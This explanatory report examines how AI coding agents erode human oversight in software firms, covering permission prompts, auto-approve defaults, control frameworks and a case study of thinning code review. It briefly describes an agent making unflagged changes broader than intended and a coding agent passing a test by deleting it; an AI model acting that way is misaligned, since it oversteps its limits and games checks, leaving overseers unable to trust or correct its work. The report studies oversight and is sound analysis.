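# AI agents in production systems and the people who work with them: pace, oversight and control

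## What is meant by people being pulled along by AI agents?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes several steps towards a goal and uses tools to act, for example by running commands or changing records. When asked about a billing error, an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if it fails, while a chatbot explains what might be wrong. Companies now use agents to write software, repair networks and carry out business processes, and the people who used to do that work by hand spend more of their time supervising it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of 19 experienced software developers, describes the new job as setting the direction of the work, tracking its progress and evaluating the results.

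In an ordinary case, an engineer at a firm that sells booking software has three coding agents running in three windows. Every minute or two, one of them stops and shows a permission prompt, a request to allow a particular action such as running a command or reading a file. She reads the first dozen closely. By eleven o'clock she is clicking "allow" after reading only the first few words, and for the most frequent commands she has switched on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking her each time. Before lunch, the first agent finishes and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that stays separate until somebody merges it. The change is 900 lines long. The firm expects code review, meaning that a person or a piece of software checks each pull request before the merge, and she is the reviewer. Two more pull requests arrive while she is still on the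 second file. The tests pass, so she merges all three, and by evening the changes are running in the production system, the live system that customers depend on.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They distinguished code review from action approval, which is a person's decision on what an agent may do while it works. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentage should not be generalised to all developers. It does show that people can review code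 carefully but be lax about approving actions in the same task.

People are pulled along by an AI agent when its pace and default settings change how they work and nobody decided on the change. The engineer never decided to stop reading the code, and her manager never wrote that unread code could go live. The definition excludes changes that somebody chose. A firm that weighs the risks and lets an agent merge spelling corrections unread has made a choice, though it may be a bad one. An interviewee from the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted people to approve everything at first and step back gradually as confidence in the system grew. That would also be a deliberate change, even if it ended with as little checking as the engineer did that morning.

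Job loss is a separate subject, since the engineer keeps her post and may be busier than before. Disobedient agents are also a separate subject, since hers did only what she had allowed. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by a technology chief at the network company Extreme Networks, gives a hypothetical example from outside programming. At 4 a.m. an agent finds and repairs a fault in a company's network, and in the morning someone reads the logs and moves on. The agent has also made three other changes, broader than anyone intended, and has not flagged them because its constraints did not require it to. The writer sells into this market, but he aptly describes how firms reach this point, through small, reasonable delegations that grow into "something nobody explicitly signed off on".

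### In the loop, on the loop

The usual answer to worries of this kind is to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve before the agent acts. With a human on the loop, the agent acts alone while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the two arrangements differ in kind rather than degree. No output appears without the contribution of a person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can divert a process that runs by default. Older scales of automation, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea remote operation, do not mark this difference. At one level the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at the next it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

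Baum and Laux distinguish a person who watches live and can intervene at once from one who reads the logs later and can only correct future behaviour. The network manager who reads the logs in the morning is in the second position, too late to stop last night's change. Baum and Laux add a further kind of corrective control, in which a person sets limits before the agent runs and revises them in light of what it does. One person can hold several of these positions in the same hour. The engineer acts as a gate at each permission prompt and has also set limits in advance by choosing which commands to auto-approve, though she did so mostly to reduce interruptions.

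None of these positions guarantees that any checking happens. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a person whose sign-off is mandatory is a human in the loop, however routine the signature has become. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that an approval step provides no oversight when people approve as a matter of routine. Other positions avoid this weakness but have their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position "over the loop", where people set objectives and review overall performance, and compares how the positions fail. People who approve each decision start rubber-stamping as volume grows, people who monitor the system become less vigilant over time, and people who review overall performance notice harm to individuals late.

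*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes finer distinctions, sorting agents by which of five roles is left to the user. It takes one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five roles while keeping the model, its tools and its computer the same.

| Role of the user | How the work is divided | The report, as an example |
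|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on demand | The agent suggests search terms and summarises a page when asked |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The agent reads the literature, the user keeps the data analysis |
| Consultant | The agent leads and comes back for advice; the user can comment or pause it, but may have no way to take over | The agent drafts a plan and redrafts it after comments |
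| Approver | The agent involves the user only when blocked or before consequential actions | The user supplies a password and confirms the format |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs and shut it off | The finished report arrives |

Only the division of work changes from row to row, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and does not follow automatically from a more capable model. But their definition concerns how far an agent is *designed* to run without its user, and being pulled along is a drift away from that design. The engineer's tools gave her the role of approver. By eleven o'clock she was closer to an observer, though the record still showed her approving things. Feng and colleagues list the risk of "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for the approver's role.

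People may also find it hard to say which role they occupy. Wu and colleagues tried the five roles as answer options on three pilot participants, who found them difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers then switched to a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. Three participants are weak evidence, but a manager who plans to write the five roles into a policy might want to try them on staff first.

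### What the study of automation predicted

Engineers who automated chemical plants and cockpits met the same difficulty decades ago. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable, so he automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not think how to automate. The operators are left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

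People do the first job, monitoring, badly. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her more fundamental objection is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because the plant installed the computer to weigh more variables, faster, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement had been good enough for that, the plant would not have needed the computer.

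Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After monitoring for long enough, the experienced operator performs like a novice. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the result. Someone summoned by an alarm also has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing, which operators who ran a plant by hand did by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Yet that person needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

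Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this argument to AI agents in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that using agents erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. Developers appear to share Bainbridge's two worries. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern and 12 named the erosion of their own understanding of the code. These are fears, and measurement is needed to show whether skill actually declines.

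The analogy with Bainbridge's plant operator is imperfect. The operator watches a panel where nothing happens, whereas the engineer oversees agents that, as Mitchell and colleagues note, produce intermediate steps and output faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The half-hour limit on vigilance therefore does not apply directly to the engineer, but the argument about checking a faster decision-maker applies very well. Unlike the operator, the engineer is also trying to finish her own work using the agents she oversees. She does have an advantage over a pilot, who cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to think, because a pull request can wait a few days at little risk to anyone. Waiting does more harm once an agent is changing a production system, or once the firm has come to rely on the faster pace.

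*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes the use of automation from three ways in which people's relation to it goes wrong. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate tasks, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine.

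When harmful actions are rare, most warnings about agents can be false alarms, even if the checking tool catches nearly all the harmful actions. If one action in a thousand is harmful, and the tool flags 99% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, it will raise about 51 flags per thousand actions, of which about one is real. It is sensible for a person to learn to ignore such a tool, but they will then ignore the real warning too.

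In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, an engineer who clicks "allow" without reading what she is approving is misusing automation. But they also say that abuse can promote misuse, so the problem may lie in how others set up her work rather than in her character. Being pulled along is mostly a form of abuse in this sense, although the word suggests that someone carelessly introduced the system all at once, when in many cases it took hold gradually through individual settings and deadlines.

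### When a person is in control

The most developed account of the difference between control and its appearance comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that a person can be present and able to press a button, yet lack the information or the options to influence what matters. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

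They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings, so that its behaviour would change if either changed. Good results do not prove that a system does this. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well but turned out to be detecting the snow behind the wolves. A coding agent that makes a failing test pass by deleting the test has the same defect, because it follows the instruction literally without responding to the reason for it.

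Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's other condition is tracing. For anything the system does, at least one person who designs or uses it must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control, even though everyone acts in good faith, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. The same could happen with the company that sells a coding agent and the engineer who merges the agent's work.

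Effective control is control by a person who understands what the agent is doing and has the time, means and authority to change or stop it. Tracing requires that understanding. Tracking requires the agent's behaviour to change when the person's reasons change, which in daily work takes both the means to change or stop the agent and the authority to use them. The person also needs time because an operator called in by an alarm, as in Bainbridge's example, arrives with no feel for the process.

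Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reached a similar list by asking what someone needs to reduce a risk: causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay focused on the task) and fitting intentions. They exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where people disregard the overseer's objections by default. The plain test does not cover intentions. It assumes that the person wants to catch mistakes, but an engineer with a delivery target may mainly want to get rid of the prompt.

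By this test the engineer had the means and authority to refuse all morning, since every prompt came with a button to do so. But she ran out of time, and soon after she no longer understood what the agent was doing. The test does not require her to watch every step, however. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that control can work at a distance, through people who planned well beforehand. An agent that repairs a network at night can be under effective control if someone who understands it has set its limits, can see whether it kept to them, and can tighten them or undo the repair.

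The engineer's firm believes that an engineer reviews every change. The oversight gap is the difference between the checking that people assume when they write a rule or a job description and the checking that takes place. Mitchell and colleagues write that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight", though Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch the errors of automated systems. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured case by case. Approval records are a poor measure, because a considered approval and a reflexive one leave the same entry. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well they intervene, how long it takes them and how much mental effort it takes. For example, a firm could plant a known fault in a pull request and see who notices it.

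## What makes agents spread through the work faster than anyone planned?

More large companies have moved from trying out AI agents to scaling them over the past year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people across many industries, which the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. At firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said their firm was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, a stage beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller firms the share stayed at 22%. The share of large-firm respondents who reported no use of agents fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth in scaling came from firms that already had trials under way.

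Each respondent answered for a whole firm, and 72% of those who described their own use of AI were executives or senior managers. People in these jobs know what their firm has bought and announced but are less likely to know how closely anyone reads what the agents produce.

Surveys of developers show a steeper rise. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from Stack Overflow, the company that runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 31% of respondents to the company's 2025 annual survey used agents at work. In a smaller survey of about 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026, 59% did. Both figures include occasional users, but daily use grew fastest, from 14% to 37%. Another 17% of the 2025 respondents did not use agents yet but planned to. If all of them had started and nobody else had, the share would have reached 48%. Developers therefore seem to have taken up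 agents faster than they expected, though this is only a hint because the two surveys reached different people.

The current level of agent use is much less certain than its growth. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. More than 15,000 developers took part, and JetBrains weighted their answers to resemble the world's developers. JetBrains also sells programming tools and agents of its own. In Stack Overflow's April survey, only 51% of full-stack developers (those who build both the visible and the hidden parts of an application) used agents weekly or more. Because that figure covers only developers, the other professions in the survey cannot explain the gap. Differences in recruitment, or in what people count as an agent, probably explain more of it than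 the few weeks between the surveys. Stack Overflow's next annual survey does not settle the matter, because it combined coding assistants and agents in one answer. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 65.9% of respondents chose that answer. Our World in Data adds that the respondents are volunteers and that Stack Overflow reworded its question about AI tools in 2026.

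More than half of the employed developers who use coding agents told JetBrains that agents had helped with over 60% of their development tasks in the past month, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). Uber attributes more than 70% of its pull requests to agents, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). The article rightly warns that this doesn't mean 70% of the code, because pull requests vary too much in size. Outside software, where companies use agents depends on their industry's main business. Tinkoff and colleagues found that retailers use agents most in marketing and sales, while manufacturers use them in supply chains and production.

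Leaving aside the 6% of respondents who credit AI with substantial profits, only about a quarter told McKinsey that their firm had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI. Most agents therefore enter jobs and approval steps designed for work at a human pace. Managers, vendors and users then drive up the use of agents, often without deciding who will check the extra work.

### Managers who count usage

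A mandate is a management demand that staff use AI or reach a productivity target with it. A firm can state a mandate openly or impose it by changing what it measures. According to Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), some firms reward staff for the number of tokens they consume, as a proxy for performance. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and vendors bill by them. Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when assessing its engineers.

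An engineer can raise either number by starting more agents and letting them run longer, but not by reading their output carefully. If the engineer in the opening example had rejected her 900-line pull request and asked for a shorter one, her score might even have dropped.

Managers seem to know that their organisations track the wrong measure of AI's effect. The Japanese technology site ITmedia, in *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026), reports further results from JetBrains' survey. In it, 51% of technical managers said that their organisation tracks token use, the most common measure, but only 30% placed it among the most useful. While 39% called time saved useful, only 28% said that their organisation tracks it. A plausible reason is that token counts arrive with the bill, while measuring time saved requires estimating how long the work would have taken without the agent.

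Consultants encourage firms to make employees' use of AI a factor in performance management. Tinkoff and colleagues list this among the "best practices" of what they call AI high performers, respondents who attribute at least 5% of their firm's operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. There were 92 such respondents, and a survey cannot show whether the practice helped produce the profit or whether profitable firms just have more elaborate AI programmes. Executives who read the list will probably still take it as advice.

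Cost slows the spread of agents. One respondent in five told McKinsey that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. A firm that rewards people for using tokens must also pay for them, and in some firms the budget may limit the use of agents before anyone asks how much of the agents' work the staff can check.

Workers can also feel pressure to use AI when no manager is pushing them. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) quotes Marc Backes, a senior engineer at the software company Directus, whose manager does not push him to use AI. He feels the pressure from the industry, where people now see writing code by hand, and even reading it, as the old way. "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind," he says. In a Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times, Brian Elliott, a former technology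 executive who advises on the future of work, says he has heard people say that engineers should run ten agents at once, while he himself has learned to run two or three.

Stack Overflow gives executives a larger role. It reports that 50% of senior executives use agents daily, against 40% of full-stack developers, and suggests that usage is lower among students and academic researchers partly because they have no workplace productivity goals. The numbers support this only weakly. The executives' percentages could come from a group of just 14 people, and 38% of students use agents daily, almost the same share as developers. Academic researchers are lower, at 28%. Many firms clearly measure and reward usage, but none of these surveys can show how much of the growth the rewards have caused.

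### Trust that grows with use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can see what users do as well as what they report. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

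The researchers interpret the gradual rise as trust building steadily. That is probably part of it, but an average can rise smoothly even if each person switched abruptly, on different days. The people at the two ends of the curve also differ. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to leave an agent alone from the start.

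Anthropic also measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months of the study. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. So a small group of users began handing over much longer jobs, and few people will watch an agent for 45 minutes.

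The growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models cannot fully explain it, and that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft make a similar argument. All three companies stand to gain if customers give models more autonomy.

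Some of the trust followed better results. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People would be expected to step in less often when the work was going better. But Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a task had succeeded, so the improvement in the success rate needs an independent check.

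The same records show that experienced users still watch what Claude Code does. They interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. The Decoder concludes that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, since the rate nearly doubles but more than nine in ten turns still run without interruption.

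The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption therefore shows that someone was at the keyboard, but not necessarily that they caught a mistake.

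People also supervise agents less as tasks get more complex. Anthropic examined tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its programming interface. Other companies use this interface to build agents on Claude. People had some involvement in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of the calls for highly complex ones. A cautious manager would have required more involvement in the complex tasks. Anthropic's explanation is mostly that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

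The agent's own questions partly make up for this. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks. These questions are a useful safeguard if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may not.

### A change of default

When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code required a person to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. According to the study, this default pushed new users towards approving actions one by one. Somebody had therefore chosen to loosen the controls in the 20% of early sessions that used auto-approve.

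Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans would default to automated approval, in which a software check instead of a person allows or blocks the agent's actions. Users who had pinned a default kept it, and those who had only chosen a different one might see a single prompt asking whether to switch. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. On 22 October, the company added that new sessions in most other Claude apps on these plans would get the same default the following week. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached their organisations.

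A default in Claude Code affects many people. According to JetBrains, 39% of professional developers used it at work in mid-2026, up from 18% in January. On 13 August, a subscriber who had never opened the settings was approving its actions herself. The next day, after a notice on her screen, she no longer did so in new sessions. Anthropic made this change deliberately and published its reasons, but her employer may not have made any choice. If it didn't, the firm was pulled along in the sense defined earlier.

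Anthropic mainly argues that many users had already loosened or turned off the old controls. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had also switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

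For these users, the new default can increase checking, because automated approval suspends the broadest standing rules while it runs. But a new user who would have read each prompt carefully loses an effective check. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how well people read the prompts, and in Anthropic's tests the software blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The default also applies to those sessions, so the user has to remember to switch to manual review.

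The company also had commercial reasons. It says that automated approval makes it more practical to leave a model running for hours, and that users of the mode on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Early adopters may already have been more productive, so the mode may not account for the whole increase. If it does, a team that switches will have about 25% more pull requests to review, and the announcement does not mention any extra reviewers.

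Some firms chose automated approval themselves, while others can get it through an update. Garner Health, a health technology company, made it the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted it because managers noticed that engineers who were tired of permission prompts had been drifting towards bypassing the checks altogether.

### Work that feels faster

People keep using a tool that seems to save them time, but they can be wrong about whether it does. The best-known evidence, now mainly of historical interest, comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It studied 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks between February and June 2025. According to Libnanews, they worked on large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. Wu and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that the developers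 took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up.

The trial cannot show whether today's agents slow anyone down. It was small, it used tools from early 2025, and its developers had known their projects for five years, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers do. The finding about the developers' mistaken belief is likely to hold for longer. They were skilled and were judging their own work on familiar code, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong.

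Other trials from the same period found gains. Libnanews describes a paper that combined three experiments with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed American company. The researchers gave randomly selected developers access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and estimated that those who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week. Completed tasks measure activity, however, and can rise while quality falls. Wu and colleagues cite another study, in which most participants preferred working with Copilot although it improved neither their speed nor their success. In these studies, the measured effect ranges from a clear loss to a clear gain, and people liked the tools or felt faster even when the tools did not help.

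In 2026, 76% of developers who regularly use AI told JetBrains that they write code faster, IT之家 reports. But 58% of developers said they spend more time reviewing what AI produces, and 42% said they spend more time correcting or rewriting it. The same person can report all three, so whether the whole job has become faster depends on whether the time saved writing code exceeds the time added by reviewing and fixing it. People notice an agent finishing a file in a minute more readily than they notice an afternoon of scattered checking.

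In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, while 37% reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Both results can be true, because profits can lag and teams can spend the time they save on changes that no customer pays for. Still, the results give managers little reason to treat the feeling of speed as a measurement. According to ITmedia, 40% of technical managers in organisations that do not measure the return on their AI spending are satisfied with it anyway.

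A team that believes it has become faster may promise more for the next quarter and then need the agents to keep that promise, whether or not the belief was right. This is plausible, but none of these studies followed a team long enough to test it.

### Agents that people keep under tight limits

Many people still restrict what their agents can do. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval, and 69% worked with a single agent. These figures measure something different from Anthropic's finding that 62% of Claude Code users had loosened their permissions at some point, which counts anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. Such a user can truthfully say that she rarely lets an agent run alone. She may also consider an agent supervised when she is sitting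 next to it and reading something else.

*Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, similarly found, as cited by Anthropic, that agents in production tend to be simple and to work under human supervision. The survey predates much of the growth of 2026, so it is better evidence of how firms began using agents than of how they use them now.

Anthropic's figures for its programming interface, from late 2025 and early 2026, are also fairly reassuring. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. But Claude made these classifications, and when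 Anthropic's researchers checked some by hand, they found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true level of supervision is probably lower.

Nearly half of those tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in other fields. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance can take a lot of effort. Agents could still spread in those fields for reasons other than trust. An employer can count tokens in a legal department as easily as in an engineering team, and since October 2026 Anthropic has been extending automated approval well beyond its coding tool.

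## What happens to review when agents write more than people can read?

When agents write more code, a firm has more to review. People can spend more of their time on review, changes can wait longer, reviewers can read less closely, or software can take over the reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company through a period when all four happened. The paper's figures come from the company's logs, so they don't depend on reviewers' memories of how carefully they read.

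### A company that set out to double its output

The company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of doubling engineering productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Engineers could use commercial coding tools, first Cursor and later Claude Code, with no cap on spending. He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

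In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, ten months after the email, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, so the company had met its target. But other things could have raised output, including pressure from the target itself. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't show whether the tools caused the increase either, because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues.

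He and colleagues therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then removed the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month until she starts using AI in August, and 26 a month afterwards, a rise of 30%. If her coworkers' output rose by 10% over the same period, the estimated effect of AI is the remainder, about 18% (1.30 divided by 1.10). The design is "staggered" because developers started in different months, which helps to separate the effect of starting from the effect of anything that happened to the whole company on a single date, such as the email.

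The method assumes that without AI the developer's output would have changed in step with her colleagues' output. Output was flat in the months before people adopted the tools, which supports the assumption but doesn't rule out that an eager developer changed other habits in the same month she started using AI.

By this method, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using the AI tools and kept rising as she used them more. Together, these two effects predict 1.46 times the earlier output at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. He and colleagues treat this as their main estimate. Most of the predicted gain comes from the link between accumulated use and output. Productive developers accumulate use faster, so this link may partly reflect their existing productivity rather than an effect of the tools. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption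 at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues reply that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. AI probably raised output at this company, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the main estimate suggests.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Reviewers therefore faced more pull requests, and these tended to be longer.

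### What the reviewers did

The company also had more active developers by April 2026, so total pull requests rose faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of people who reviewed code rose to only 1.5 times its early-2025 level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The remaining human reviews were silent approvals, in which a person approves a change without commenting, and these stayed at around half of all pull requests. Meanwhile, automated review, in which an AI tool reads the change and reports problems, rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests.

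These percentages are shares of a total that tripled, so the underlying counts changed differently. The table shows what the counts would be for every 100 pull requests the company opened in early 2025, if the percentages start from the same baseline as the volume.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
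| With silent approval only | 50 | about 150 | about 3 times |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| With automated review | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total number of changes tripled and the share without human review roughly tripled too, from 0.11 to 0.32. Most of these changes probably had some check. If software reviewed 84% of pull requests, at most 16% had no review by either people or software, so software reviewed at least half of the changes that people skipped.

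Human review did not collapse. People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer commented on only about 11% more. This fits another finding by He and colleagues, that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention for the kind of reading that leads to a comment. They probably read less carefully as they silently approved more changes, and longer ones, although a reviewer can study 60 lines closely and find nothing wrong.

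Changes that did get a written comment from a human reviewer took longer to merge. He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first saved work to the merge. For these pull requests, the threshold for the slowest tenth rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, then settled at around 73 in 2026. The threshold for all pull requests fell back much further, because the company was sending a smaller share of them through that queue. Late in the period, the company began to let software approve some changes without a person. He and colleagues recommend that firms plan their capacity to review code as carefully as their capacity to write it, which this company evidently had not done. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

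Review thinned for all pull requests, not just those written by agents, and by the end of the period about 90% carried the company's AI label anyway. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People were just as likely to review the AI-written ones and wrote about 9% more comments on them, and those changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

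### Fewer readers, but no more reversals

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. If unread changes were full of faults, the company should have had to undo more of them. He and colleagues also looked for quick repairs. In the week after an AI-written change went in, its author was more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same codebase. But the author was also more likely to open a new feature there, by almost the same margin, so these authors seem to have just been busier. The paper's conclusion that quality did not suddenly drop is reasonable but narrow.

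The number of faults can grow while the revert rate stays steady. If 1% of changes need undoing, a company that merges three times as many changes has three times as many faults to undo, and its customers notice the number of faults. Before anyone reverts a change, somebody also has to notice the fault and trace it to that change, which is harder when nobody has read the code. Developers may also write a fix instead. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times as high as before, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new, because they did not have the company's records of reported faults.

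Some problems would also appear too late to be in the records. AI-written pull requests increased most steeply after November 2025, only five months before the records end. A design that makes next year's changes harder would not lead to a revert by then, and neither would a security hole that nobody has yet exploited.

The result is also a problem for defenders of human review. The company stopped human review of a further fifth of its changes, and if reviewers had been catching many faults there that nothing else caught, some sign of the loss should have appeared. Automated review may have made up for it, or staff may have skipped review mostly on safe changes. Many of the lost reviews may also never have caught much.

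### Review in public projects

One well-funded company with a public target is an unusual case. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, review by agents alone for 23%, and visible human participation in only 16%.

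People often leave no visible review on human-written changes either, so those figures are less bad than they sound. Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects and found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

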